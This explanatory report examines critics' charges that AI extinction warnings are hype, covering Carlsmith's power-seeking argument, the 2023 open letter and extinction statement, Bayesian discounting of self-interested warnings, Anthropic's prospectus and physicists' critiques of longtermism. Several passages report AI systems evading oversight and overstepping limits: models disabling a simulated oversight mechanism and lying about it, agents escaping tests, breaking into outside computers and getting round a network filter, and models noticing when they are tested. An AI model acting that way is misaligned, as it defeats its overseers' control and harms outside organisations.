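# Physicists and science communicators who call AI extinction warnings hype

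## What the warnings claim and how critics object

Some scientists and AI developers have issued extinction warnings, which are public claims that AI could kill all or nearly all humans. These warnings draw on the idea of existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. In this report, an AI-risk advocate is anyone who argues publicly that existential risk from AI is serious, and a critic is anyone who considers extinction warnings exaggerated, unscientific, self-interested or distracting. Critics often point instead to present harms, the damage AI already does through fraud, deepfakes, job loss, copying of creative work and energy use.

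Physicists and science communicators have argued on both sides of the debate over AI extinction warnings for more than a decade. They often misunderstand each other because "AI could kill us all" can refer to at least three different scenarios, and "that's hype" to at least five different objections.

### Takeover, pandemic and war

The best-known story is takeover. A superintelligence, meaning a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, gains control of the world and humans cannot get it back. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke a version of this story into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070, on his account:

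1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that model accurately what gaining power would achieve.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways turn out much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
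4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

The probabilities multiply, so someone who gives every step an 80 per cent chance gets about 26 per cent for the whole chain. Lowering just one step to 5 per cent brings the total under 2 per cent. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated about 5 per cent in 2021 and more than 10 per cent a year later, and he called the estimate subjective and highly unstable. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Even a small p(doom) alarms longtermists, who think that effects on the far future, and on the many people who may live then, should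 weigh heavily in what we do now.

Many versions of the warning add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that capabilities increase very fast. Carlsmith puts less weight on this than others do, and his argument would still hold if such a rapid increase were proved impossible.

Advocates of the warnings usually argue that a capable AI system will tend to seek power, whatever it ultimately wants, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this inference fails. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Advocates therefore have to show that AI systems would want power badly enough to accept the permanent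 disempowerment of humanity in order to get it, and Thorstad finds no argument that shows this. He also asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds.

That last exchange is weak evidence, because what a chatbot writes about a hypothetical tells us little about what an agent does. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions with software tools, often for hours. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Those tests were artificial too, and the report says models that behave this way typically fail in basic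 ways or get caught. It also says experts disagree about extinction. Some think it plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

A pandemic made with AI help would involve different steps. Somebody has to want to cause one. AI then has to give that person uplift, which is how much AI help raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with other sources such as the internet. The person still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials, get the laboratory work right and release something that spreads faster than health authorities can respond. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on uplift mixed. Earlier trials found little or no effect, but they used small samples and models that soon went out of date. A more recent trial, with the models' safeguards off, found substantial uplift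 over the internet alone. That trial also used stand-in tasks, because weapons law and treaties make it hard for researchers to test the real ones. Some experts maintain that the remaining practical barriers would stop most novices.

In the war scenario, AI could contribute to escalation in several ways. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, in a 2025 paper for SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Stockholm, distinguish between escalation that a government intends, escalation that occurs when a government unknowingly crosses a rival's threshold, and escalation by accident or unauthorised action. Military AI can contribute to these even when it isn't connected to a nuclear weapon, because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. If one state uses AI to mount a cyberattack on a satellite that serves both kinds of forces, the other state may respond as though its nuclear deterrent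 had been attacked, and software that speeds up decisions leaves less time to find out otherwise. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they will keep humans in control of nuclear use, but this doesn't address the risk from AI used outside nuclear weapons systems.

AI could also weaken deterrence directly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that AI-based intelligence work may make missiles and submarines much easier to find, giving every nuclear power more reason to fear losing its arsenal in a surprise attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such methods, even if a superintelligence were behind them. The three reply that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could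 make a government quick to launch. If they are right, exaggerated claims about AI are themselves dangerous, and people who worry about an AI war have a reason to want less hype.

The pandemic and war scenarios don't require a machine with its own goals. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), automated systems, human decisions and bad information can together escalate a war, and a biological attack would be ordinary human malice with better tools. So a critic who dismisses AI takeover as science fiction has not yet answered the other two scenarios. Matthew Warren, a cybersecurity professor, called the extinction talk "all hype" in *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, a set of comments published by the Australian university RMIT in 2023, and then named autonomous weapons in Chinese and Russian hands as part of the biggest AI risk. These views are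 consistent because a war or a pandemic can kill enormous numbers of people and still leave survivors. Showing that AI could cause extinction therefore takes more evidence than showing that it could cause a catastrophe.

### What AI systems could do by 2026

It matters when a dismissal was made, because the systems keep changing. By February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Systems of the same generation still had trouble counting objects in a picture and recovering from simple errors in long tasks, and Bengio and colleagues judged that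 they lacked the combination of skills needed for a takeover. They also reported that the length of task agents can handle had doubled every seven months on average since 2019, so their half-hour figure was probably out of date by the autumn. By then, agents had also escaped from tests and broken into the computers of outside organisations. In October, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of recursive self-improvement had arguably begun, given how much AI engineers now rely on coding agents.

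Set against that, the claim by Matt Duckham, another of the RMIT commentators, that the technology is "just statistical models of word frequencies" reads as a sentence from 2023. It may have been a fair gloss on how such models learn. As a ceiling on what they can do it has not held up. Advocates' claims date as well. When physicists first warned the general public, their examples of progress were self-driving cars, Siri and a computer that won at *Jeopardy!*

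### Physicists on both sides

Those examples come from an article that Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek (2014) published in the *Independent*, a British newspaper, on 1 May 2014. Russell is a computer scientist, and the other three were physicists, including Wilczek, a Nobel laureate. Hawking and colleagues wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They thought such AI was possible because no physical law prevents particles from being arranged so that they compute better than the particles in a human brain. They added that machines might repeatedly improve their own design, an idea they credited to Irving Good in 1965, and complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the danger.

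The writers had ties to some of those institutes. *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, a notice from CSER, the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, lists Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as the centre's advisers. Tegmark also co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, according to a Scientific American article that repeats Hawking's remark to the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The call for more research therefore came partly from people close to the institutes that would do it, though that doesn't make their article wrong.

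Ten years later, the Nobel Prize in Physics became part of the argument. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 prize for work that enables machine learning with artificial neural networks. Their work drew on neuroscience and the physics of atomic spins, as Physics Today's *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) explains. Hinton, a computer scientist, said at the Nobel press conference that he worried about systems "more intelligent than us that eventually take control", according to Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel prize for physics*. Hopfield, who began as a condensed-matter physicist, said he was "very unnerved by something which has no control", according to Geo News' *Nobel laureate who helped create AI 'worried'* (2024).

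The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson hosted Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, on the StarTalk podcast episode *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*. Becker thinks the predictions of AI's prophets are mostly fantasy. One of his arguments, as a rival podcast summarised it in *Dear Neil deGrasse Tyson, You're Wrong About the Singularity*, is that exponential growth always reaches a limit. In 2026, Tyson hosted the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, which was on AI. But that year he also called for a global treaty to ban the development of superintelligence, as TechRadar reported in *That branch of AI is lethal*.

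Training in physics qualifies someone to answer some of the questions these warnings raise. A physicist can say whether the laws of physics rule out a machine that out-thinks people, how much energy it would use and how long a growth curve can keep rising. Carlsmith cites physical comparisons such as the speed of neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, and that of computer clocks, which can run about ten million times faster. Physicists are also practiced at making rough estimates and asking what observation would count against a claim.

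All of that bears mainly on Carlsmith's first step. Whether companies will deploy systems they do not understand is a question about incentives, and whether trained systems will seek power is a question for machine-learning research, with some philosophy. Assessing the pandemic scenario takes virologists, and assessing the war scenario takes people who study nuclear command. Hawking's point about particles shows that superintelligence is possible in principle, not that it will come soon or turn hostile. Becker's ceiling does not rule superintelligence out, since a curve can level off far above human ability. A Nobel prize for neural networks is good evidence that the winner understands neural networks, but not that they understand corporate incentives, virology or nuclear command.

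### Five charges

Critics make five charges against extinction warnings, often in one breath:

1. The warnings are false, or at least nobody has given good reason to believe them.
2. They are untestable, and so not science.
3. AI companies gain from them, and we should therefore discount them (the self-interest charge).
4. They crowd out other questions about AI.
5. They shift blame from companies to machines, as though software would do the harm and nobody had chosen to build it.

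Either of these charges can be true without the other. Suppose the head of an AI company announces that its next model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The company gains because investors hear that the model is powerful. Then a careful trial finds that novices with the model do far better than novices with only the internet. In that case, the charge of self-interest holds but the charge of falsehood fails. The 2014 article is closer to the reverse case. Its writers worked at universities, not AI companies, so the charge of self-interest fits them poorly, but they could still have been wrong.

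The first two charges also conflict. Anyone who shows that a claim is false has tested it, so a critic cannot make both charges at full strength against the same claim. Testability is also a matter of degree. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers should expect to live to see his claims confirmed or falsified, though confirmation would come too late to act on. Parts of the chain can be checked earlier. Uplift is the easiest to measure, since a researcher can give one group the model and another only the internet. But no one can rerun a nuclear crisis without the software to compare the outcomes.

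Fan Yang, a researcher who also commented for RMIT, addressed blame, writing that the danger depends on how people design, program, supervise and use AI. Many advocates of the warnings could agree. Carlsmith's second step concerns the incentives to build and deploy AI, and according to the 2014 article, AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it. The objection applies best to speakers who describe superintelligence as something that will arrive on its own.

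### Four kinds of crowding out

Crowding out is the charge critics most often leave vague. It contains four separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One objection is that people who hear about extinction come to care less about present harms. Lisa Given, an information scientist at RMIT, said in 2023 that such warnings draw people's attention away from misinformation, bias and the abuse of AI tools already in use. Researchers have since tested this claim in experiments. Warren made the broader claim that extinction talk displaces concern about global warming, pollution and famine, which an experiment on attitudes to AI would not settle.

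Another objection concerns expert airtime. Philip Ball (2026), writing in the magazine Prospect, reports the linguist Emily Bender's complaint that interviewers treat people from industry as the experts and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". The mechanism is clear, since a news programme has a fixed number of minutes, but to test it someone would have to count guests and topics before and after the warnings became common.

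Research money has clearly moved into existential risk from AI. The 2014 article found four non-profit institutes, while Thorstad in 2026 lists government institutes, AI companies, grant-makers and university centres, all putting significant resources into the subject. A critic still has to show that this money would otherwise have gone to research on problems such as discrimination by hiring software, rather than being new money attracted by extinction warnings.

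The claim with the most at stake is about law-making. In a passage Ball quotes, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues that regulation built around "a future fantasy" means giving up on governing the technology we have. But the lack of laws has other explanations. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration wants to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win a race with China, which is a reason to regulate less regardless of what anyone believes about extinction.

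The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments read, covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability, but kept fraud, deepfakes and job loss. It described itself as complementing work on the broader concerns, including that of a United Nations panel. To use this change as evidence about law-making, a critic would need to find a bill on one of the dropped subjects that stalled because legislators were busy with extinction.

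## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge of self-interest

The self-interest charge became common in 2023, when people who were building AI put their names to two public appeals about its dangers.

### The letter and the statement

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, published the first appeal in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories mentioned disinformation and lost jobs, and asked whether we should "develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", a line quoted in New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*. Elon Musk, who had given the institute money, signed the letter. So did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as Morozov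 notes in *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) puts the final number of signatures above 30,000.

No pause had followed by the end of May, when another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, more than 350 people signed, including Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. CXOToday's *Advanced AI and Extinction Risk* adds Tegmark, the musician Grimes and the podcaster Sam Harris to the list, and says the organisers kept the text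 short so that worries about severe risks wouldn't get lost among arguments over privacy and misuse.

Unlike the March letter, which asked AI laboratories to stop some of their work, the May statement made no specific request, so a chief executive could sign it without changing any plans. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, called the statement a "coming out" for people in the industry who had kept their fears private.

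The statement was so short that it also attracted people who agreed on little else, so not all of its 350 signatures were forecasts of extinction. Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, qualified his signature within two days in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023). He worries about catastrophe from AI and robots because they act directly on the physical world and because one flaw can expose every machine of the same type to attack. But he expects people to see new dangers coming long before they arrive, and he ended the essay by telling himself to stop signing group statements.

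### "Hold me back"

In the best-known image of the charge, the American media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to a would-be street fighter who relies on his friends to restrain him. He wrote that they were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'", as if what they had was so powerful that the rest of us must stop them using it, and called this a form of bluffing. Popular Science quoted the line as a response to the May statement, but the longer passage in CXOToday shows that Rushkoff was writing about the March letter and its six-month moratorium.

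Rushkoff saw the warnings as a bluff, so he also had to argue that the product was weak. He said programs like ChatGPT only strung likely words together, and offered as proof that ChatGPT couldn't say whether a pound of feathers or five pounds of lead weighed more. That argument is less convincing now, given what AI systems could do by 2026. His other argument, that companies profit from seeming dangerous, doesn't depend on how good the systems are.

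Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the May statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker also thought it distracted people from present harms. Hendrycks replied that attending only to present harms would be as reckless as ignoring them.

These critics saw the warnings as a sales pitch. An AI researcher writing in The Conversation the day after the statement appeared pointed to a different benefit, favourable regulation. Almost everything that went into ChatGPT was in published research, so competitors could copy it. According to a memo apparently leaked from Google, neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting defence against competitors. Altman had suggested at the White House that the government should license companies to train AI. Frightened lawmakers might introduce such licences, which small firms and open-source projects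 would struggle to get. Emad Mostaque, who ran a smaller AI company, called licences "a kinda moat".

Other critics suspected vanity more than greed. Scott Galloway, who writes about business, described the promise of salvation and the threat of extinction as "two covers of the same song", both expressing the industry's narcissism. Adam Becker has since included a version of this charge in his wider case against the industry's ideas about the future. New Lines Magazine pointed out that hype and panic were coming from the same men, Musk and the later-convicted cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who kept their names in the press by sounding the alarm. It added that both men might believe their own warnings, a possibility critics often leave out.

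### Two essays from September 2026

The charge came back in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The news site Zeteo commissioned an essay from each side and ran the two essays on consecutive days.

Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, was sceptical of the idea that humanity may have ten years left, writing that this is "what some in the tech industry want us to believe". Marx compared the story to the plot of a science-fiction blockbuster and advised readers not to assume that people in the industry are "the most trustworthy narrators" of where the technology is heading. This is more careful than calling the warnings a bluff, because Marx questions the reliability of the people giving them, who could still be right.

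Marx was responding to a researcher who had just resigned and was attacking his former employers. The researcher's warning was also bad for Anthropic's business. The investor David Sacks, who has long accused the company of using safety fears for political advantage, said it should delay selling shares to the public until someone had investigated the claims. A critic can still argue that the researcher had absorbed the beliefs of his workplace, but it is much harder to argue that he was advertising for it.

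Nate Soares wrote the companion essay, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. He thinks that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current methods, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies. He says a weaker view, that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction, has become mainstream among AI researchers. He also asks why the companies don't just stop if they are so worried, a question that troubles many people who hear their warnings. Marx and Soares both distrust the companies, but Marx suspects them of overstating the danger, while Soares thinks the danger is real and the companies are adding to it.

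Soares had already faced the charge in a podcast, *Will AI Kill us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025). He said that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had always aimed to build machines that exceed humans at all mental tasks, not chatbots. Jon Bateman, the host, answered that more people probably see such talk as public relations and "a narrative for investors". Soares said he takes it seriously.

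According to Sözcü's *Google mühendisi '10 yıl içinde hepimiz öleceğiz' diyerek kehanetini açıkladı*, he puts the probability of extinction within the next ten years above 50 per cent and has not contributed to his retirement account for about ten years. His decision not to contribute is good evidence that he means what he says, because he will be poorer in old age if he is wrong. A critic could still accuse him of self-interest, since he has a bestselling book on the subject and heads an institute that exists because of this risk, but the decision makes that charge less convincing.

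### Motive, effect and truth

Set out in steps, the argument behind the charge runs like this:

1. A person who believes AI could kill everyone also believes that it is, or soon will be, extremely powerful.
2. AI companies gain when investors, customers and lawmakers believe that.
3. The companies would therefore issue extinction warnings whether or not the risk was real.
4. A warning that somebody would issue either way is no evidence of the risk.
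5. We should therefore disregard it.

The second step concerns a warning's effect, and the third concerns its motive. These are separate, because a company can gain from a warning that its staff sincerely believe. Rushkoff himself told Popular Science that most of the signatories "mean well."

Even if all five steps in the charge of self-interest hold, they show only that the company's warning isn't evidence about the risk. They don't show whether the warning is true, and they leave us with whatever other reasons we already had for thinking the risk large or small.

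How much to discount a warning is a matter of arithmetic, and invented numbers are enough to show how it works. Suppose you start out 10 per cent confident that the risk is real. You think an AI company would warn with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.6 if it were not, because warnings are good for business. The company then warns. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, your new confidence is

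(0.10 × 0.8) ÷ (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.6) = 0.08 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.13, or about 13 per cent.

Suppose the warning comes from an outsider with nothing to sell, who would speak up with probability 0.5 if the risk were real and only 0.1 if it were not. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.05 ÷ 0.14, or about 36 per cent, that the risk is real. The outsider is less likely than the company to warn you of a real danger, but the outsider's warning raises your estimate of that probability much more because outsiders seldom raise false alarms. The table adds two more imaginary speakers.

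| Speaker (all figures illustrative) | Chance of warning if the risk is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Your belief afterwards, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% |
| Outsider with nothing to sell | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% |
| Sincere believer who would warn whatever the evidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Company that warns mostly when its product is harmless | 0.6 | 0.8 | 8% |

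A warning is evidence against the risk only in the last row. For that row to apply, a critic would have to show that companies warn more when there is less to fear, perhaps because a firm with a dangerous product would keep quiet to avoid lawsuits. That could happen, but it's a stronger claim than critics usually make. A company's silence would also have been evidence, and on the figures in the first row it would have lowered your belief in the risk from 10 per cent to about 5.

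AI-risk advocates often answer the charge of self-interest by showing that the people who warn are honest. But for a warning to raise our estimate of the risk, the speaker must also be someone who would have kept quiet if the evidence had pointed the other way.

Readers also can't simply add up signatures. Two outsiders who had reached the same view independently would raise an estimate of 10 per cent to about 74 per cent. But people who sign the same statement have often read the same books and talked to one another, so each further signature adds much less evidence than the one before.

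### What the speakers did

Nobody can observe the 0.6 in the company's row, but we can look at what people did when a sincere warning should have left them worse off.

Some of the warnings are older than the companies. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote a book with Soares, played an AI locked in a box and tried to talk human gatekeepers into letting him out. According to The Spectator, he told them beforehand that the "AI" was dangerous to humanity, and at least two let him out anyway. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a web forum whose users have worried about AI ever since. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and by then Hawking and his co-authors had also given their warning. So the companies didn't invent the danger to sell a product. Concern about the danger even helped create one of them, since researchers who worried about safety left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. A company can still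 make commercial use of an idea it inherited, and New Lines Magazine suggests treating the views of a group that has spent years on one fear with the usual scepticism. Some of the group's members may belong in the table's third row.

Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023, four weeks before the statement, saying that the technology he had helped build now scared him. His later warnings are therefore hard to read as advertising for an employer. But he was 75 and already famous, so he had less to lose by leaving than a younger researcher would have had. His departure also isn't evidence about the motives of the executives who signed the statement and kept their jobs.

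OpenAI has since made decisions that gave up commercial value. In August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. In September it stopped training its most capable models altogether after an agent got round a network filter. At the end of that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Altman also signalled that OpenAI would hold off on selling shares to the public as safety risks mounted.

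These decisions are the best evidence against the street-fighter image, because OpenAI turned out to have something it needed to hold back. They are weaker evidence about extinction, since a company that had never thought about it might also withdraw a product that broke into other people's computers, if only to avoid lawsuits. The pauses do show that some of OpenAI's safety talk describes a real problem, and that the company will sometimes lose money over it.

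Other conduct supports the charge. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change can be defended sincerely, because a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But this reasoning is also very convenient, since it would let any company in a race continue, however dangerous it thought the race was. Soares's question applies most directly to this case.

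Anthropic has since promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the promise at the opening bell on the day its shares began trading, in November, as DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports. Tegmark, the AI-risk advocate whose institute ran the 2023 letter, accused the leaders of AI companies of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while boasting of it to prospective investors as a "competitive advantage". Like the critics, he thinks that the companies' public words and private plans don't match, but he concludes that the public should be more frightened.

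The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is weak evidence for or against the charge of self-interest, because both frightened and cynical executives would have signed it. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking "in unintended ways", but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On a podcast he hosted with the AI-risk advocate Liron Shapira, the author Robert Wright described it as the companies saying that they would police themselves. Trump wanted them to do so. After meeting the executives, he said that the industry needed no government guardrails because "they love our country", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*.

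Donating to a political fund costs more than signing a statement. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes rules which "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the fund is spending millions on at least 48 races for Congress. Meanwhile, Brockman had signed the White House accord on OpenAI's behalf, and other OpenAI executives called for federal safety rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* reports a separate $25 million gift to Trump's own fund.

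OpenAI says that the couple donated to Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and Brockman has written that supporting AI does not mean opposing regulation. The couple later dropped a second $25 million pledge. Brockman explained in an internal message that the fund kept reflecting on the company and had become a distraction for its staff. He did not say that he had changed his mind about the fund's aims.

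The donations are also a problem for critics. In 2023 many of them said that companies were spreading fear to get regulation that would shut out competitors, but three years later the president of the leading company was paying to stop regulation. The two can be reconciled, because a large company might prefer one light federal law to fifty stricter state ones, and might talk about danger to help get it. Leading the Future says it wants a single national framework, and one of the candidates it backs supports a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. But this is a different theory from the one critics put forward in 2023, and it needs evidence of what the companies asked lawmakers to put in the law.

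### Extinction as a risk factor

Anthropic's share prospectus shows how hard it can be to infer a motive from a text. Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a prospectus that lists what could go wrong. A draft of Anthropic's leaked at the end of September 2026, and the company published the full document on 26 October. Anthropic tells investors in it that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence is more guarded than the headlines about it, because Anthropic attributes the concern to people inside and outside the company and makes the danger depend on a lack of proper safeguards.

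In his Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Hiltzik offered three explanations for the warning while the document was still secret. Anthropic might simply be prudent, since its chief executive had discussed the risk publicly and omitting it would have raised questions. It might be "doom-bragging", advertising the power of its product by calling it deadly. Or it might want to distract investors from its 2025 operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion.

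The distraction theory is the weakest of these, because Anthropic disclosed the losses in the same prospectus as the extinction warning, and newspapers reported both in the same articles.

Legal caution explains much of why Anthropic's prospectus mentions extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei has put his p(doom) at between 10 and 25 per cent. If a company's chief executive says that in public and its prospectus leaves it out, shareholders who later lose money have an obvious complaint. The State of AI, a small news outlet, argued before the filing that Anthropic could talk about extinction at little risk to itself until its officers had to sign a legal document about it. But the signature adds less than this suggests, because companies usually get into trouble for hiding risks in a prospectus and rarely for listing too many.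 A well-advised company in Anthropic's position would include the warning whether or not the risk was real.

For the same reason, the length of the risk section proves little about how worried the company is. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public and 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

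Legal caution is only part of the explanation. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and whose owner had signed the 2023 pause letter, had to follow the same rules when it listed in June 2026. SpaceX's filing gave about 38 of its 277 pages to risks, while Anthropic's draft gave about 80 of 261, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Few companies, if any, had told investors that their product might lead to human extinction. So Anthropic's lawyers had some choice, and the company's beliefs or its image must have influenced what they wrote.

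Some passages look like salesmanship. Anthropic calls its way of handling the danger a "different approach from that of a typical company", and says of building reliable and secure AI that "the market will reward it". Together, these lines present the danger as a reason to buy from Anthropic. Other passages would make poor advertising. The company admits that its models may notice when researchers are testing them, which limits its ability to judge whether they are safe, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A boastful company might call its product too powerful, but it would have little reason to add that it has trouble judging whether the product is safe. A company might admit that out of fear or on the advice of a careful lawyer.

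Despite the warning, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, and its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day. Critics can take this as a sign that such warnings attract investors. But contributors to MIT Technology Review thought that warning of catastrophe from your own products is "hardly an obvious marketing strategy", as Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports. The sale can't settle the question, because there was no sale of the same shares without the warning to compare it with.

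Spending would be a better guide to what Anthropic believes. The draft prospectus describes safety work as costly and its returns as unclear, but gives no figure for it. Anthropic said earlier in September that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety during one sample week in July. One week is too short to show a trend, and nobody has agreed how much a company with Amodei's p(doom) should spend. But if Anthropic published that share every quarter, investors could see whether it rose as the models became more capable, and the company would struggle to reconcile a falling share with its warnings.

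## Sabine Hossenfelder and Adam Becker on longtermism, growth and energy

A company with doubtful motives can still issue a true warning, so some critics attack the ideas instead of the companies. Two physicists have done this at length. Sabine Hossenfelder, a theoretical physicist with a popular YouTube channel, has criticised longtermism and argued that limits on energy and data will hold AI back. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, the astrophysicist turned writer whom Tyson interviewed, attacks the futures that Silicon Valley's billionaires and the thinkers they admire hope for or fear.

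Hossenfelder and Becker disagree about many things. Hossenfelder expects AI to outsmart people soon. Becker told the Italian newspaper Domani in September 2026 that the idea that AI is an existential risk is based mostly on science fiction.

### Caring about people who don't exist yet

Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Farrell (2025), reviewing Becker's book in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, recounts that effective altruists began with dull but effective measures such as mosquito nets, and with the principle that faraway people count as much as those close to home. The Swaddle's *How ‘Longtermism’ Is Helping the Tech Elite Justify Ruining the World* includes a passage in which the philosopher William MacAskill, who published a bestseller on longtermism in 2022, extends that principle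 to people who are distant in time.

If humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber us, which can lead to odd results when we compare expected lives saved. Suppose that ten quadrillion people (10¹⁶, an invented figure) could live after us. An action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion then saves, on average, 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁷, or ten million, lives. By this calculation, it is better than a charity that is certain to save a million people this year. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, because a mugger could use the same reasoning to persuade you to hand over your wallet by promising an enormous reward, even if you think you are very unlikely to get it.

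Hossenfelder raised the problem in a video on longtermism, made while MacAskill's book was in the news. She also said that longtermists "don't really care about famines or floods", since those won't cause extinction, and that they accept a few million deaths so long as humanity survives. She joked that anyone who has put away a bag of chips to have more children and fill the galaxy is a longtermist. In the last minute, she agreed that the distant future deserves protection, provided that people alive now and the environment are protected too.

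Effective altruists who discussed the video online disagreed about how much of it to accept. One thought it unfair but shared Hossenfelder's discomfort that so many of the movement's ideas had come from a handful of philosophers around Oxford, and was unsure how to resolve Pascal's mugging. This person also accepted her point, taken from the philosopher Peter Singer, that how bad extinction would be depends on how we value lives that have not yet begun. But the same person objected that ranking one problem above another does not mean being indifferent to the second, and that longtermism does not tell people to have more children. Another called the video a political hit job. A third guessed that Hossenfelder had read hostile press coverage and repeated it.

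The most useful replies came from people who conceded more. One thought "don't really care" was roughly accurate for longtermists who only maximise expected value. Another advised longtermists to admit that they care less, in the ordinary sense of the word, about famines and explain why they think that is right. This is a better answer than complaining about the video's tone, because money and time spent on one cause cannot go to another, and people in a famine have some claim to an explanation.

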